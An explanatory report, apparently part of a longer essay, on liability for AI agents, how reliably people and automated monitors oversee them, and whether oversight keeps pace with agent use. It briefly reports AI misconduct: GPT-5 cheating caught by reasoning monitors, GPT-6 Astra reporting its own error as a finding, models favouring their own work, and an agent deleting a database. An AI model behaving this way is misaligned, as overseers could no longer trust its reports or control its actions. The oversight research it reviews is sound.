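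The answer changes if the vendor's platform offers only one payment permission that covers both refunds and charges. The vendor could then fix the problem once for all its customers, much as Railway did when it delayed deletions after the PocketOS incident. So a court would need to know both who switched the permission on and whether a narrower one was available and easy to find.

The test depends on estimates that companies rarely have, and each side will say the other's precautions were cheaper. It also conflicts with vendors' usual contract terms. If the retailer compensates shoppers for harm caused by a flaw in the model, a liability cap or a missing warranty may stop it from recovering the money from the vendor. The loss stays with the retailer even though the vendor could have avoided it more cheaply. This is a good reason to let outsiders claim directly against vendors in some cases,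 as the Product Liability Directive allows and Mobley is trying to do.

### Does liability change what an agent does?

A clerk tempted to approve a dubious refund knows she could lose her job, but an AI agent has no job to lose. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry". Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off after a mistake, but the agent wasn't trying to avoid either outcome when it acted.

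Liability therefore affects an agent only through the organization that runs it. DeBardeleben argues that the organization must turn its liability into controls and records before the agent acts; otherwise liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". The refund agent would need narrow permissions, independent approval for sensitive actions, and a rule to stop when its authority is unclear. The retailer would also need a way to reverse payments.

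Whether he is right depends on what liability is for. Moffatt received compensation even though liability had not led Air Canada to take reasonable care over its chatbot beforehand. Compensating victims is a large part of what liability law does, and it doesn't require any limits on the agent.

The argument is stronger when the aim is to prevent harm, because the threat of a lawsuit does not by itself stop an agent that is about to make a payment. But instead of limiting the agent, a company could keep clerks for difficult cases or decide not to use an agent, and a vendor could train a better model. DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that we already handle autopilots and medical devices by holding people and organizations responsible. His examples come from scientific computing, and he offers no data on whether companies that face more liability put tighter controls on their agents.

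Liability may also be too small to justify the cost of controls. In the holiday case, the agent handles 3,000 requests a day and wrongly refuses 10% of them for two weeks, for a total of 4,200 refusals. At $90 each, shoppers lose $378,000, but if only 2% of them pursue the money, the retailer pays $7,560. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of such a fault whenever the model changes. The retailer then expects to pay $756 per change, so a manager who looked only at legal claims would not spend $5,000 on a test. If the retailer had to repay everyone, the expected cost would be $37,800 per change, and the test would be well worth the money.

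Collective lawsuits and regulators matter because few people will sue over $90. A regulator such as the CMA in the UK can order a company to compensate all its customers. If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group of 15,000 applicants, so that each has to sue alone, many probably won't, and vendors will have less reason to look for bias in their tools.

Liability can also discourage the record-keeping that DeBardeleben recommends, because a detailed log may be the best evidence against the company that kept it. The Product Liability Directive partly counters this by letting courts presume a defect when a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. AB 316 contains no such presumption, so a Californian shopper may be unable to prove what a retailer's agent did, even though the retailer can't blame the agent.

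## How well do people oversee agents?

The retailer's plan for its refund agent relies on people noticing mistakes. A clerk approves refunds above $200, and a supervisor who checks 100 decisions a day has nearly five minutes for each. Experiments from 2026 suggest that even with that much time and the authority to stop the agent, they would miss many mistakes, especially those that look like ordinary work.

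### Recruiters who had better AI

Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has been reliable. In an often-cited experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them, chosen at random, an algorithm's recommendations. According to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge each applicant's math ability, which wasn't obvious from the application.

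Big Think reports that recruiters with a better AI did worse than recruiters with a lower-quality one. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while the others stayed more critical. Dell'Acqua explains that people have less incentive to pay attention when the AI is better, so an inattentive person with a good AI can do worse than an alert person with a mediocre one.

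According to the account that Collins quotes, the recruiters also became "less skilled in their own judgment", but forty-four résumés seem too few to show that anyone lost a skill. Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same worry in 1983, when she pointed out that automating routine work takes away the practice people need to step in when the automation fails. For AI agents, the evidence is mostly people's own impressions, such as that of a programmer who told interviewers that her coding was getting rusty.

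Deferring to an AI isn't always a mistake, either. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which a medical AI is right 90% of the time and doctors are right 80% of the time, and asks how the doctors would know which answers to overrule. In the research it reviews, human involvement tends to lower the accuracy of an AI's decisions. But average accuracy is a poor measure for agents that can do a lot of damage in one step, because it gives deleting an order database the same weight as paying one refund incorrectly.

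### Programmers who had time to look

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a competent reviewer with enough time. In the study, 36 people who knew Python worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and they moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

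Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In one of the easier tasks, the code ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill, a fault that would be familiar to the retailer. Participants fixed that fault 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the fault in the hardest task.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did more checking than the task required, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. They often reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, but neither was likely to reveal the fault. In 35 attempts, they produced evidence that could have exposed it, such as a test that included a refund. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but didn't see what it meant.

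Participants were also confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix. A manager would therefore have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure.

Beginners fixed about 17% of the faults, and even advanced programmers fixed only 57%. The study had only seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the fault, so the difference doesn't prove that more time leads to better checking.

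The researchers chose faults that would pass the checks, so these figures don't measure what share of all errors a company's reviewers would catch. They show that a person can be competent, unhurried and active and still approve bad work. The supervisor of the refund agent could spend his five minutes confirming that the order exists and the amount matches, and never ask whether the holiday policy applied.

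### Too little information to disagree

Reviewers also need enough information to tell when they should reject a request, and the approval screen may not provide it. The review *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow "this action", without describing it.

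*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that poor or missing user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

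Giving people more to read doesn't necessarily help them oversee agents better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants. In the first, one participant ended up with fries they hadn't asked for in a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held two.

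For the third study, the researchers designed a clearer display. It listed the task's requirements, marked each one as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the relevant screenshot. Participants who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Participants judged 77% of results correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, too small a difference to mean much with twelve people. When they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

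The green check marks may be part of the reason. They came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display still showed a check mark. A refund dashboard that shows "policy applied: yes" would have the same problem if the agent supplied the "yes".

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of these requests, but that rate alone doesn't show inattention, since most of the commands are probably safe.

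Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

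Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check in its "auto mode", which reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

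The refund clerk is in a similar position to the testers. If 97 of every 100 large refunds are fine, approving all of them is nearly always right and saves time. But if the agent proposes a $2,000 refund for a $200 coat, approving it out of habit costs the company $1,800.

### Do experienced users grow careless?

Anthropic's research on agent autonomy also looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with practice. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

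Anthropic thinks experienced users now supervise agents by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* agrees that this shift is deliberate, not reckless. The Decoder was less impressed, pointing out that these users give agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The reasons people interrupt Claude give Anthropic's reading some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had what they needed, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. People do watch, but many interruptions have little to do with catching a dangerous action.

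We would also expect interruptions to rise if people were just as careful as before. People who approve each step can object by refusing a request, but once they switch off the requests, they can only object by interrupting. To tell whether they had become more careful, we would need to know how many errors people missed with and without approval requests, which Anthropic's data don't show.

Other evidence is mixed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so the same people who click through individual commands seem to read plans. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems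 in practice*, likewise found that developers do much of their supervising before the agent starts, by setting limits and planning with it. But the developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, the same shortcut that let so many hidden faults through in the Python study.

Both readings are probably true, but of different decisions. People get careless about the fortieth command but stay careful about the plan. Anthropic's reading is less reassuring, though, because a human appeared to be involved in 87% of the simplest tool calls on its public platform, compared with 67% of the most complex ones.

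People also need enough time to step in. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and issuing a refund takes less. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different outside programming, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Agents can also stop themselves to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and the agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner.

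### Ben Green's objection

If people are this unreliable as overseers, requiring human oversight may do harm. Green (2021) made this argument about government algorithms before agents were common. It surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask. It also found that the policies legitimize faulty systems as a result, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in the loop. This creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability, while the front-line worker may become a "moral crumple zone," blamed for the system's failures.

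Suppose the retailer's executives let an agent pay $5,000 refunds only because a clerk must approve each one. If the clerk refuses one bad refund in seven, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the executives have accepted most of the risk they meant to avoid, and the clerk will be the person who approved the bad refunds.

Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification democratically before the agency could go ahead.

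*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help identify overseers who can't succeed, such as the junior supervisor who couldn't pause the agent. But it is hard to know in advance whether someone meets them. The Python programmers could change the code and had all the information they needed to understand it, but they still missed most of the hidden faults.

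Others accept much of Green's criticism and conclude that oversight should be organized differently. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, still considers human oversight a necessary safeguard, but proposes building it into the structure around the AI instead of relying on people to react to requests. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it as it runs, and auditing it afterwards. It considers all three necessary and none sufficient.

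Anthropic opposes rules requiring a human to approve every action because, it says, they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather regulators asked whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but its position is fairly close to Green's view that oversight has to be shown to work.

The best reply to Green may be that a weak check is still better than none, since a clerk who catches one bad refund in seven still stops that one. This is right as long as the retailer keeps its other controls as tight as they would have been without her. Green argues that organizations don't, because having a human check persuades them to go ahead. His public review has no obvious equivalent in a private retailer, but his demand for evidence still applies. Executives should know how many errors the clerk catches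 before they count her as a safeguard.

### Which designs help?

The clearest gains come from giving reviewers more relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

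Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four versions of an approval screen. Each person made twelve decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
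| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the added facts. The summary seems to have helped further, but its effect is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference between the last two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, and they refused slightly more legitimate actions. Even with the best screen, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

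Reducing the number of approval requests is a popular idea, but the result is less encouraging. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group decided whether to approve each action, an automated reviewer decided for the second, and the third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

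The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11. But the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that was asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The group with rules had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", then said yes when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Yan's results also complicate Anthropic's. The automated reviewer blocked about six points less overreach than the people who approved every action, a gap that could be due to chance. Yan's automated system differed from Anthropic's, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Still, compared with software, people may be better at judging whether they wanted something done than whether a command is dangerous.

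An automated check can also act on its findings without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little disruption to legitimate work. The retailer could get some of this benefit by automatically blocking any refund larger than the item's price, which would stop the $2,000 coat refund even if a tired clerk missed it.

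Several other designs are common in guidance or seem sensible, but these studies don't test them directly.

| Untested design | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about irreversible actions | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests | A comparison with asking about everything |
| Show whether an action can be undone | *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests it | Any measure of its effect on decisions |
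| Approve the plan instead of each step | Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands | Whether the rejected plans were the bad ones |
| Plant test errors to keep reviewers alert | Programmers caught more faults after seeing their earlier results | A control group that saw no results |

The last row refers to the break halfway through the Python study, when participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden faults before the break and 51% after it. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 came from only six people, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, occasional planted errors won't keep a clerk alert for long.

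Planted errors are more clearly useful as a measurement, and they would give the retailer the evidence that Green asks for. Suppose the retailer puts 20 wrong refunds into the clerk's queue over a month and she catches 15. Her detection rate is 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The retailer should make sure that no money goes out if she approves a planted refund. Anthropic's study took an equivalent precaution by changing only the text that testers saw.

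If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, people would have few requests to read, assuming Anthropic's estimate of 0.8% is about right. But someone has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and that can be debatable, as Dayos's treatment of access requests shows. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. Its own testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so this advice is odd unless people read rare requests more carefully than routine ones. That is plausible, but Anthropic's study didn't test it.

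## Is agent use growing faster than the capacity to oversee it?

A company's oversight capacity is the amount of agent activity that its people and monitoring tools can check well enough to catch errors and act on them. It depends on how many actions they check as well as how well they check them. For example, a clerk who catches most of the bad refunds she reviews still misses every one that never reaches her.

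Agent use is probably growing faster than the capacity to oversee it at companies that let employees build their own agents, but this is less clear at big banks. The trend toward agents taking on longer tasks is fairly well measured. There is much weaker evidence on how many agents companies run and how much of their activity anyone checks.

### Longer tasks

METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

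Longer tasks take up more oversight capacity even if the number of agents stays the same. Suppose a reviewer needs a tenth of the time a person would have needed to do the work. She could check a one-hour task in six minutes, but a 27-hour task would take her 2.7 hours.

METR's figure is weak evidence about office work, though. It is based largely on software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and it reflects a success rate of only 50%. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

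Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks people give to AI are far shorter than METR's horizon suggests. He compares projections of that horizon with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are converted from models' scores on a different index, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If he is right, reviewers have more time to adapt than METR's trend suggests, provided the number of tasks doesn't rise too quickly.

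The number of agents is harder to measure. As Alexander and Xiao point out about banks, adoption has no clear definition, so any percentage of firms "using agents" depends on what the survey counted. Such a percentage also doesn't distinguish a firm with one agent from a firm with a thousand, though only the second is likely to have too few reviewers.

### What governance staff report

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* gives some idea of the second kind of firm. Two researchers at Credo AI interviewed ten people who work on AI governance, mostly about large companies that were expanding their use of agents, and combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives. Credo AI sells governance software, so it benefits if companies worry about overseeing agents. The researchers also thank the company's own experts for their insights, so it is hard to tell how independent the interviewees were.

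The interviewees described "agent sprawl". Tools that require little or no programming let ordinary employees build agents, and some companies had thousands, many of them unmonitored and some duplicating each other's work. An agent usually runs with the access of whoever built it. One interviewee in healthcare explained that an employee who isn't allowed to see patients' records can get them through an agent built by a colleague who has access.

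Nearly all the interviewees wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. They also wanted a map of which agents can call which others, and a card for each agent listing its owner, autonomy, connections and evidence that it has no more access than it needs.

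That map gets complicated quickly, because doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the connections someone might have to rule out. Forty agents form 780 possible pairs, and 80 form 3,160. Most pairs will never interact, but the company needs the map to know that.

In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automated safeguards that block policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper gives only the share who rated it highly critical, 40%, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

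All of these figures measure what executives want. The paper doesn't report what share of agents the executives' companies had listed, assigned to a named owner or monitored, or how many people did the monitoring. Ten interviews can show that sprawl happens but not how common it is.

A company can't work out the first of those shares from its inventory alone, because the inventory leaves out unregistered agents. Suppose the retailer's inventory lists 40 agents, and a search of login records finds another ten that employees built themselves. The inventory covered only 80% of the agents, though the retailer had believed it was complete.

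### Forty agents and twelve reviewers

The retailer's 40 known agents average 500 actions a day each, or 20,000 in total, not counting the unregistered agents. The refund agent is the busiest, with 3,000 decisions a day. The retailer decides to review a random 5% of the actions.

That is 1,000 reviews a day. At four minutes each, they take about 67 hours. If a reviewer can check carefully for six hours a day, the retailer needs 12 reviewers, who together can do at most 1,080 reviews a day.

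Reviewing every action would take 223 people a total of 1,333 hours a day. If each action saves a clerk one minute, the agents save 333 hours a day, a quarter of the time needed to review them. Reviewing 5% of actions would take a fifth of the time saved. Few companies will buy agents and then pay people to redo all their work, so most actions will go unreviewed even at a company that takes oversight seriously.

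Suppose 1% of actions are wrong, or 200 a day. A random 5% sample would contain about ten of these errors. If reviewers recognize 40% of them, about the rate at which programmers fixed hidden faults in the Python study, they catch about four.

Under random sampling, the share of errors caught is the share of actions reviewed multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate:

5% × 40% = 2%

Better training can't do much about this, because even perfect reviewers would catch only 5% of the errors.

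If the agents' work doubles and the retailer hires no more reviewers, the same 1,000 reviews cover 2.5% of 40,000 actions. The reviewers still catch four errors a day, but the number they don't catch rises from 196 to 396. A manager who tracks only the number of reviews completed or errors found would not notice that the share of actions reviewed had halved.

The unregistered agents also lower the share of actions that get reviewed. If the ten extra agents also take 500 actions a day each, the retailer is reviewing 1,000 actions out of 25,000, or 4%, and none of the reviews cover the agents it knows least about.

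However, the 2% figure makes random sampling look worse than it is, because some faults repeat. In the holiday refunds case, the new model wrongly refused 10% of requests, or about 300 a day. A 5% sample would contain about 15 of those refusals, and reviewers would recognize about six on the first day. Recognizing one would be enough to pause the agent and look for the rest. This assumes the reviewers know about the holiday policy, and if they don't, they could approve all 15.

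Random sampling is much worse at dealing with a single disaster. If an agent deletes the order database, there is a one in 20 chance that the day's sample includes the deletion, and even then the database is gone by the time someone reviews the sample.

### Reviewing the risky actions first

The retailer can make better use of the same 12 people by choosing what they review. It might send them large refunds, changes to customer records and messages sent to many shoppers at once. The share of errors caught is then the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed group, multiplied by the detection rate.

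Suppose the riskiest 1,000 actions contain 30% of the errors, or 60 a day. The reviewers catch 24 of them, which is 12% of all errors and six times as many as they would catch by random sampling. These are probably also the more expensive errors, so the reviewers could prevent more than 12% of losses.

| How the retailer uses 1,000 reviews a day | Errors a day | Errors in the reviewed group | Errors caught | Share caught |
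|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 20,000 actions | 200 | 10 | 4 | 2% |
| At random, 40,000 actions | 400 | 10 | 4 | 1% |
| Riskiest first, 20,000 actions | 200 | 60 | 24 | 12% |
| Riskiest first, 40,000 actions | 400 | 60 | 24 | 6% |

If the number of risky actions doubles along with everything else, as in the last row, reviewers can only look at half of them. Reviewing by risk lets the retailer start with better coverage, but that coverage still halves every time the work doubles.

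It also depends on someone knowing in advance which actions are risky. A refusal doesn't take money from the retailer, so the holiday refusals would probably have counted as safe. The 12 reviewers could have spent two weeks checking large refunds while the agent turned away thousands of shoppers. Keeping some reviews random would be better. If the retailer uses 900 reviews on risky actions and 100 on a random sample of the rest, the reviewers have about a 47% chance of recognizing a wrong refusal on the first day and about an 85% chance within three days. That seems worth catching two or three fewer risky errors a day.

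The retailer could also review more heavily for a few days after each model change, when its auditors should be sampling anyway. But its staffing plan may be too optimistic. Auditors traditionally test individual steps, such as whether someone approved a payment. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, explains in Daly's *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (2026) that with agents, they must also test the whole sequence, including paths nobody expected. An agent that looks up a customer, changes the address and sends a replacement lamp has taken three actions that may each look fine. If a reviewer has to follow the sequence to see that the address change was fraudulent, four minutes may not be enough, and the retailer may need more than 12 reviewers.

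### How much can automated monitors do?

Software can check all 20,000 actions, while the retailer couldn't afford enough people to do the same. The simplest check is a fixed rule, like the block on refunds larger than the item's price. For errors that no simple rule describes, the retailer could use a second language model to read each action and flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

Whether this saves any work depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose the monitor flags 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct actions. With 19,800 correct actions a day, it would raise 990 false alarms and catch 140 real errors. Checking all 1,130 flags would take 75 hours, more than the 12 reviewers can do. If the monitor blocked actions automatically instead, it would stop nearly a thousand legitimate ones every day.

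With a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor would raise 338 flags, 198 of them false alarms. Four reviewers could check them all. If they still recognized only 40% of the real errors flagged, they would catch 56 a day, or 28% of all errors. The retailer could also double the agents' work without hiring anyone, because 12 people can easily check 676 flags a day. A good monitor is therefore one of the few measures that let oversight grow with volume, although a mediocre one can keep the whole team busy with false alarms.

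Real monitors have had some success. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced while it worked, which detected many cases of the model cheating. A retailer could do the same only if its vendor let it see the reasoning. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system built to flag agents that are about to do something risky. Such warnings would be especially valuable for deletions and payments, but a research system doesn't show how well a bank monitors the agents it already uses. Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of dangerous commands in its test, is closer to a working product. However, those commands were clearly dangerous, unlike a mistake such as wrongly refusing a $90 refund.

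The evidence is less encouraging when the monitor has to judge quality. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades their output by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results from November 2026, in which none of six models met that standard and models preferred their own output to better human work. If the retailer asked the model that powers its refund agent to compare the agent's replies with the clerks', the model could favor the agent even when the clerks had done better, and the executives might use the result to justify cutting the clerks' jobs.

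In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens (the units of text a model can produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models instead of as the result of its own mistake (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A monitor that reasoned the same way would have found nothing wrong with the report.

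Newer models won't necessarily fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and sometimes more. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) gave models different characters and had them score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but models favored stories from their own family only slightly. Judging a story is mostly a matter of taste, and we can't infer much from either result about whether a model can check a fact such as whether a return arrived within 60 days.

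That difference matters when the retailer decides what to automate. A monitor can check a date, a price or an account number against a record that the agent didn't write. Relying on it to judge whether the agent handled a complaint well is riskier, so the retailer should compare its judgments with those of people who don't know which replies came from the agent. The retailer should also plant errors for the monitor to find, as it does for the clerk. Otherwise the 70% and the number of reviewers in the example above are guesses.

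### Fewer permissions, fewer agents

Narrower permissions don't require reviewers. If the platform team removes an agent's ability to delete customer records, nobody has to watch for deletions, however much work the agent does. The healthcare example suggests starting with agents that inherit all of their builder's permissions, since they will often have access they never use.

But permissions can only rule out kinds of action. The refund agent has to be able to pay $90 refunds, and no permission can limit it to the ones shoppers are owed. Removing too many permissions also defeats the purpose of having the agent, because if it can only recommend refunds, the clerks have to approve all of them again.

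The retailer could instead add agents only as fast as it can review them. Its 12 reviewers can do 1,080 reviews a day and already do 1,000. Each new agent with 500 actions a day adds 25 reviews at the 5% rate, so there is room for three more. After that, the retailer has to hire reviewers, build a better monitor, accept lower coverage or wait. At one minute saved per action, the retailer loses about eight hours of clerks' time a day for each agent it delays. The department head who wants the agent will know that number, but the few errors avoided by waiting are much harder to put in a budget request.

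Epoch's practice shows what a slower rollout might look like. Hong and colleagues report that the leading models' work met 65% of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. They still count that as a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. Epoch has partly automated one task, making basic charts, once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in one try. People still do everything else on the list. Epoch can do this easily because it is a research group that evaluates AI and has people who can say what a good chart looks like, while most companies would first have to write that standard down.

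### Does weak oversight slow companies down?

On a more relaxed view, companies won't deploy agents faster than they can manage them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best-known version of the underlying argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society more than the pace of model progress will. Two of them made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also had enormous effects but stayed within human control.

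If they are right, METR's doubling time is a poor guide to how fast agents will spread through customer service departments. Contracts, training, old computer systems and cautious managers will all slow adoption, and weak oversight might slow it too.

The lack of a way to check AI agents has slowed their use at some banks. Daly reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked outside agents' access to their systems. The banks said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent's activity or the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for authentication, thinks the banks are right to limit access until agents can carry verifiable credentials showing who authorized them and for what.

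However, these were other companies' agents, acting for the banks' customers. A bank that blocks them avoids a risk and gives up little, since others built the agents and make money from them. The decision is harder when the agent belongs to the bank and saves it money. The view at the risk conference Lipsky covered was that banks lacked the governance to run agents safely, which could mean that banks are holding back or that they are going ahead without it.

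The cases of sprawl suggest the opposite. At the companies in Credo AI's interviews, governance staff found out about agents only after employees had built them. Weak oversight can't slow down a manager who doesn't know the agent exists. It probably made these agents spread faster, because nobody asked their builders to test them, name an owner or explain why they were needed. Amazon's developers had a weekly target for using AI to write code, and such targets also push people to adopt AI sooner than they might have chosen to.

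Kapoor and his coauthors could accept all of this, because their claim is about how quickly AI changes society. A company can acquire a thousand agents in a few months without changing much about how it works, and many of those agents may do very little. But an agent can delete a database even in a company that has barely changed, so the number of agents and what they can access may matter more for accidents than how far the business has reorganized around them.

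Their argument also applies to oversight. Hiring and training reviewers, writing down what a correct refund looks like, and persuading a department head to give up some savings are all slow organizational changes, while creating another agent with a low-code tool may take an afternoon. If organizations change slowly, that will limit the growth of oversight as well as agent use, and it may limit oversight more.

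Weak oversight is most likely to slow deployment where the person who grants access expects to be held accountable for the consequences. The banks were in that position when outside agents tried to log in. The retailer could create the same situation by having its platform team refuse a login to any agent that isn't in the catalog, has no named owner, or would need more reviews than the retailer's staff can do.
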